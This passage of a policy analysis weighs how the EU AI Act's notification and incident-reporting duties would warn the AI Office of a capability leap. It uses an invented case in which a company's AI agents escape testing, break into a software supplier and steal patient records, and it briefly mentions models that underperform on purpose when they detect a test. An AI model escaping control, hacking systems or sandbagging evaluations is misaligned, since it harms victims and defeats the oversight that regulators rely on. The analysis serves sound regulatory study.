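A hospital that needs three months to close its worst security gaps would have enough time only if officials warned it after one of the first two messages, and neither message gives them a reason to. Faster reporting would not solve this, because the leap happened 63 days before release. Even if the company had called the Office the same afternoon, the hospital would have had its three months only if the release had been later.

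### Four variants

Suppose the company reaches the same ability with a new training method and only 6×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. It has no clear duty to notify, so the Office receives no notification, Framework or Model Report for this model. The company doesn't have to report the December break-in either, because the incident duty covers only systemic-risk models. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, but it would first have to learn what the model can do. If learning this and making the decision took two months from the release, the duties would start in mid-March 2028.

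The Code provides one earlier clue, because it asks signatories to tell the Office about new model designs that materially improve efficiency, if these change the risks. A company that also sells a larger model might therefore mention its new method in that model's report, but a newcomer with a single small model has no such report to write.

A company that further trains a model it notified and released long ago owes no new notification, but the Code's other rules work better in this case. The company must finish a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before it puts the improved version on the market. The Office may still receive the update after the release, since the company has five business days to send it after confirming it and can release the model in the meantime. The duty to report serious incidents also applies more clearly, because the model has already been released.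 A company outside the Code, such as Meta, has promised no Model Report, so the Office would have to ask it for the test results.

**A model never offered in the EU.** If the company never plans an EU launch, the Act probably does not cover the model, and the Office would most likely hear nothing from April to November. In December, whether the company had to report would depend on the Commission's view of escaped models. The company might report anyway, as OpenAI did in July 2026, but it could also dispute the duty in court.

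European hospitals would be no safer in this variant, so information would have to come through other governments. According to Uuk, the open letter of November 2026 supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. No such body exists yet.

**An incident without harm.** Suppose the French software company's staff notice the agents and shut them out before they copy anything. The model has shown the same skill, but the developer owes no incident report for a near miss. Unless the developer updates its Framework, the Office learns of the leap on 17 January instead of 11 December. That 37-day delay results from the victim's alertness and is unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

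### The lags and the pace of progress

Whether a delay of a month or two matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR measures this by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for tasks that models complete half the time.

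If the length of tasks doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) during a delay of t days. The table applies this formula to the delays in the invented case and in the events of 2026, counting 4.2 months as 128 days.

| Lag | Days | Growth if doubling takes 128 days | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 | 1.03 times | 1.04 times |
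| Leap to Model Report in the invented case | 63 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Start of the AI Office's powers to its questions about the 2026 incidents | 96 | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Announcement of Mythos to confirmation of ENISA's tests | 156 | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Notification to release in the invented case | 277 | 4.5 times | 8.6 times |

At this pace, capabilities advance very little before the incident deadline. The long delays come from negotiating access and from the Office's slowness to ask questions. If the trend held, the best models could do tasks more than twice as long when ENISA was testing Mythos 5 as when Anthropic announced the first version.

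These factors are rough. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the best models reached in spring 2026, so the current rate is uncertain. Longer tasks also do not translate directly into greater danger.

The factors describe steady progress, and a leap is by definition faster. Suppose the November training also made the tasks the model could complete eight times longer. That is three doublings, or 12.6 months of progress at the British rate. An official who knew the published trend and had read the April notification would have expected this ability around the end of 2028. The Model Report would correct that estimate only on the day the model became available to the public.

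### What the duties give the AI Office

A defender of the two duties could accept all of this and reply that they are worth having for what the Office can do once it receives a notification or incident report. The most obvious advantage is legal compulsion, since a company that has to notify cannot wait for a convenient moment. Since August 2026 it also risks a fine if it refuses to answer the Office's questions, whereas the British institute depends on companies' goodwill.

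The notifications also tell the Office who is training large models, and when. This is useful because the group is small. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. If the Office hears of a run nine months before release, it can book outside evaluators and decide which company to question first. Journalists and research groups can usually only estimate a model's compute after its release.

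Regular filings also create a standing contact between companies and the Commission. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Commission official, told the Commission about their incidents in July 2026 before publishing them. The duties don't fully explain this, since Anthropic was in the same position in April, when Commission officials had to ask it about Mythos.

The test records behind the messages are probably the most valuable part. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their tests, including the results, and hand them over on request. Officials can also use the trigger points in the Framework to decide what to ask for. Suppose the Office asked the company on the first of every month for its latest test results, and the company took 18 days to answer, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done in November 2026. After its 1 December request, the Office would receive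 the nine-in-ten result on 19 December, 29 days before release, even if no agent had escaped and nobody had been harmed.

According to Mondaq, the Office can request only information that a provider needs to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Test results should qualify, because the European Commission's *Recital 115* expects providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The company could still object that research before release is exempt. Monthly questions to ten providers would also give a small unit 120 sets of answers to read each year.

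The Code's chairs and vice-chairs pointed out this problem in July 2025, writing that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. They proposed a technical foresight unit and supported enlarging the AI safety unit to 100 people. By November 2026 the Office was giving the member states overviews of technological developments, so somebody there now does part of this job. A unit that knew the published trends would be much more likely to notice that a result of nine in ten departed from them.

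### Reports on escapes and near misses

The easiest reform would be to settle whether companies must report incidents in pre-release tests. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. In the invented case, the company's lawyers would then not need to debate the question on 6 December. But the Code binds only companies that sign it, and guidance cannot override the exemption in Article 2(8). A duty for every developer would probably require a change in the law.

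Near misses are harder to handle. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in December 2025. It recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs. Participants gave these ideas notable support but did not reach a consensus. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable.

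A voluntary channel would do little in the variant without harm, because six weeks before a launch the company would have strong commercial reasons not to report that its agents had broken into a clinic supplier's network. The same document also recommends that whistleblower protection cover harms that insiders foresee. This might help more, because an engineer alarmed by the November test could then contact the Office with legal protection even if her employer had broken no rule.

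Industry's main objection is that too many reports would bury the important ones. In *EU* (2025), a statement from the business software trade association BSA, policy manager Hadrien Valembois supports early-warning mechanisms but argues that requiring companies to report every time a model "hiccups" would make the system "noisy, costly, and less capable of spotting the serious incidents". BSA also wants the EU to avoid duplicating reports required by its data protection and cybersecurity laws. For example, the theft of patient records in the December break-in could require a data protection report as well as one under the AI Act.

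BSA was responding to the consultation on high-risk AI systems, which very many companies will provide. Its objection is weaker for the ten or so developers of the most advanced models, who would send far fewer reports, but it still applies because each of them runs agents on an enormous scale. Küsters makes a similar point about software that monitors models' written reasoning. A warning sign that turns up across millions of runs is no use for raising an alarm, because too few of the alarms would be real.

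The EU could deal with most of this by requiring a report when an agent leaves its test environment, gets internet access that its developer had blocked, or enters somebody else's system. These events should be rare enough for a person to read every report, and any of them would have alerted the Office to the December attack, whether or not it did harm. This rule would miss a model that shows the same skill in a secure test, so it would warn only of leaps that come with a loss of control.

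### A capability trigger and reports on internal use

The Code's chairs and vice-chairs also asked the Commission to raise the compute threshold and to explore thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities. They mainly wanted to reserve the strict duties for the few most advanced models. A capability threshold would also improve the warning. If the Act required companies to notify the Office within two weeks of a model reaching a set score on a hacking test, the deadline would be 29 November, 49 days before release. The rule would also cover the small model trained with a better method.

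Such a trigger has drawbacks. A model can't be scored until it exists, so the Commission should keep the compute trigger for its early notice. Companies could also test late or carelessly to postpone the result, and some models may perform worse on purpose when they detect a test, a problem that signatories to the Code are asked to guard against. The Commission would have to replace its tests as models became too capable for them. METR's trouble measuring time horizons above 16 hours suggests that this could happen within a year or two.

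Reports on internal use would come even earlier. Under Pistillo's reading of the Act, the Office would have the Model Report in September. The Commission's answers of December 2024 support this reading for systemic-risk models. The report would describe the model before its leap, but the company would have to update it within a reasonable time after the November training. Officials could then compare results from before and after the leap well before the launch.

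The objection to full reports is that laboratories use many versions of a model internally and drop most of them. Reporting on each would take up staff who could be testing the next version, and it would give the Office secrets about products that may never exist. A company could also avoid the duty by keeping the model away from its European staff. A shorter report, due only when a model exceeds the highest risk tier the company has reached so far, would avoid most of the paperwork, but it would still depend on tiers that the company defines itself.

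### Access for evaluators

All these proposals rely on what companies report about themselves, which is why the open letter of November 2026 calls for the EU to be able to check those reports. The planned Blueprint for structured access would help only with companies that are willing to cooperate.

The Code already goes a little further for models on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish what they find. This access starts only after release, so it would have come too late in the invented case.

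Before release, the Office could use its own power under Article 92 to evaluate models. The Commission has consulted on a draft regulation that sets out how to conduct these evaluations and choose independent experts to help, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most tests. If experts had started the day after the leap and taken 20 business days, they would have finished in mid-December, about five weeks before release.

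Early access is risky because a model with few safeguards could leak from any outside tester. Washington could also block access again, as it did with Mythos. The Office would do best to arrange access soon after the April notification, when it has months to negotiate and the company does not yet have a dangerous model to protect.
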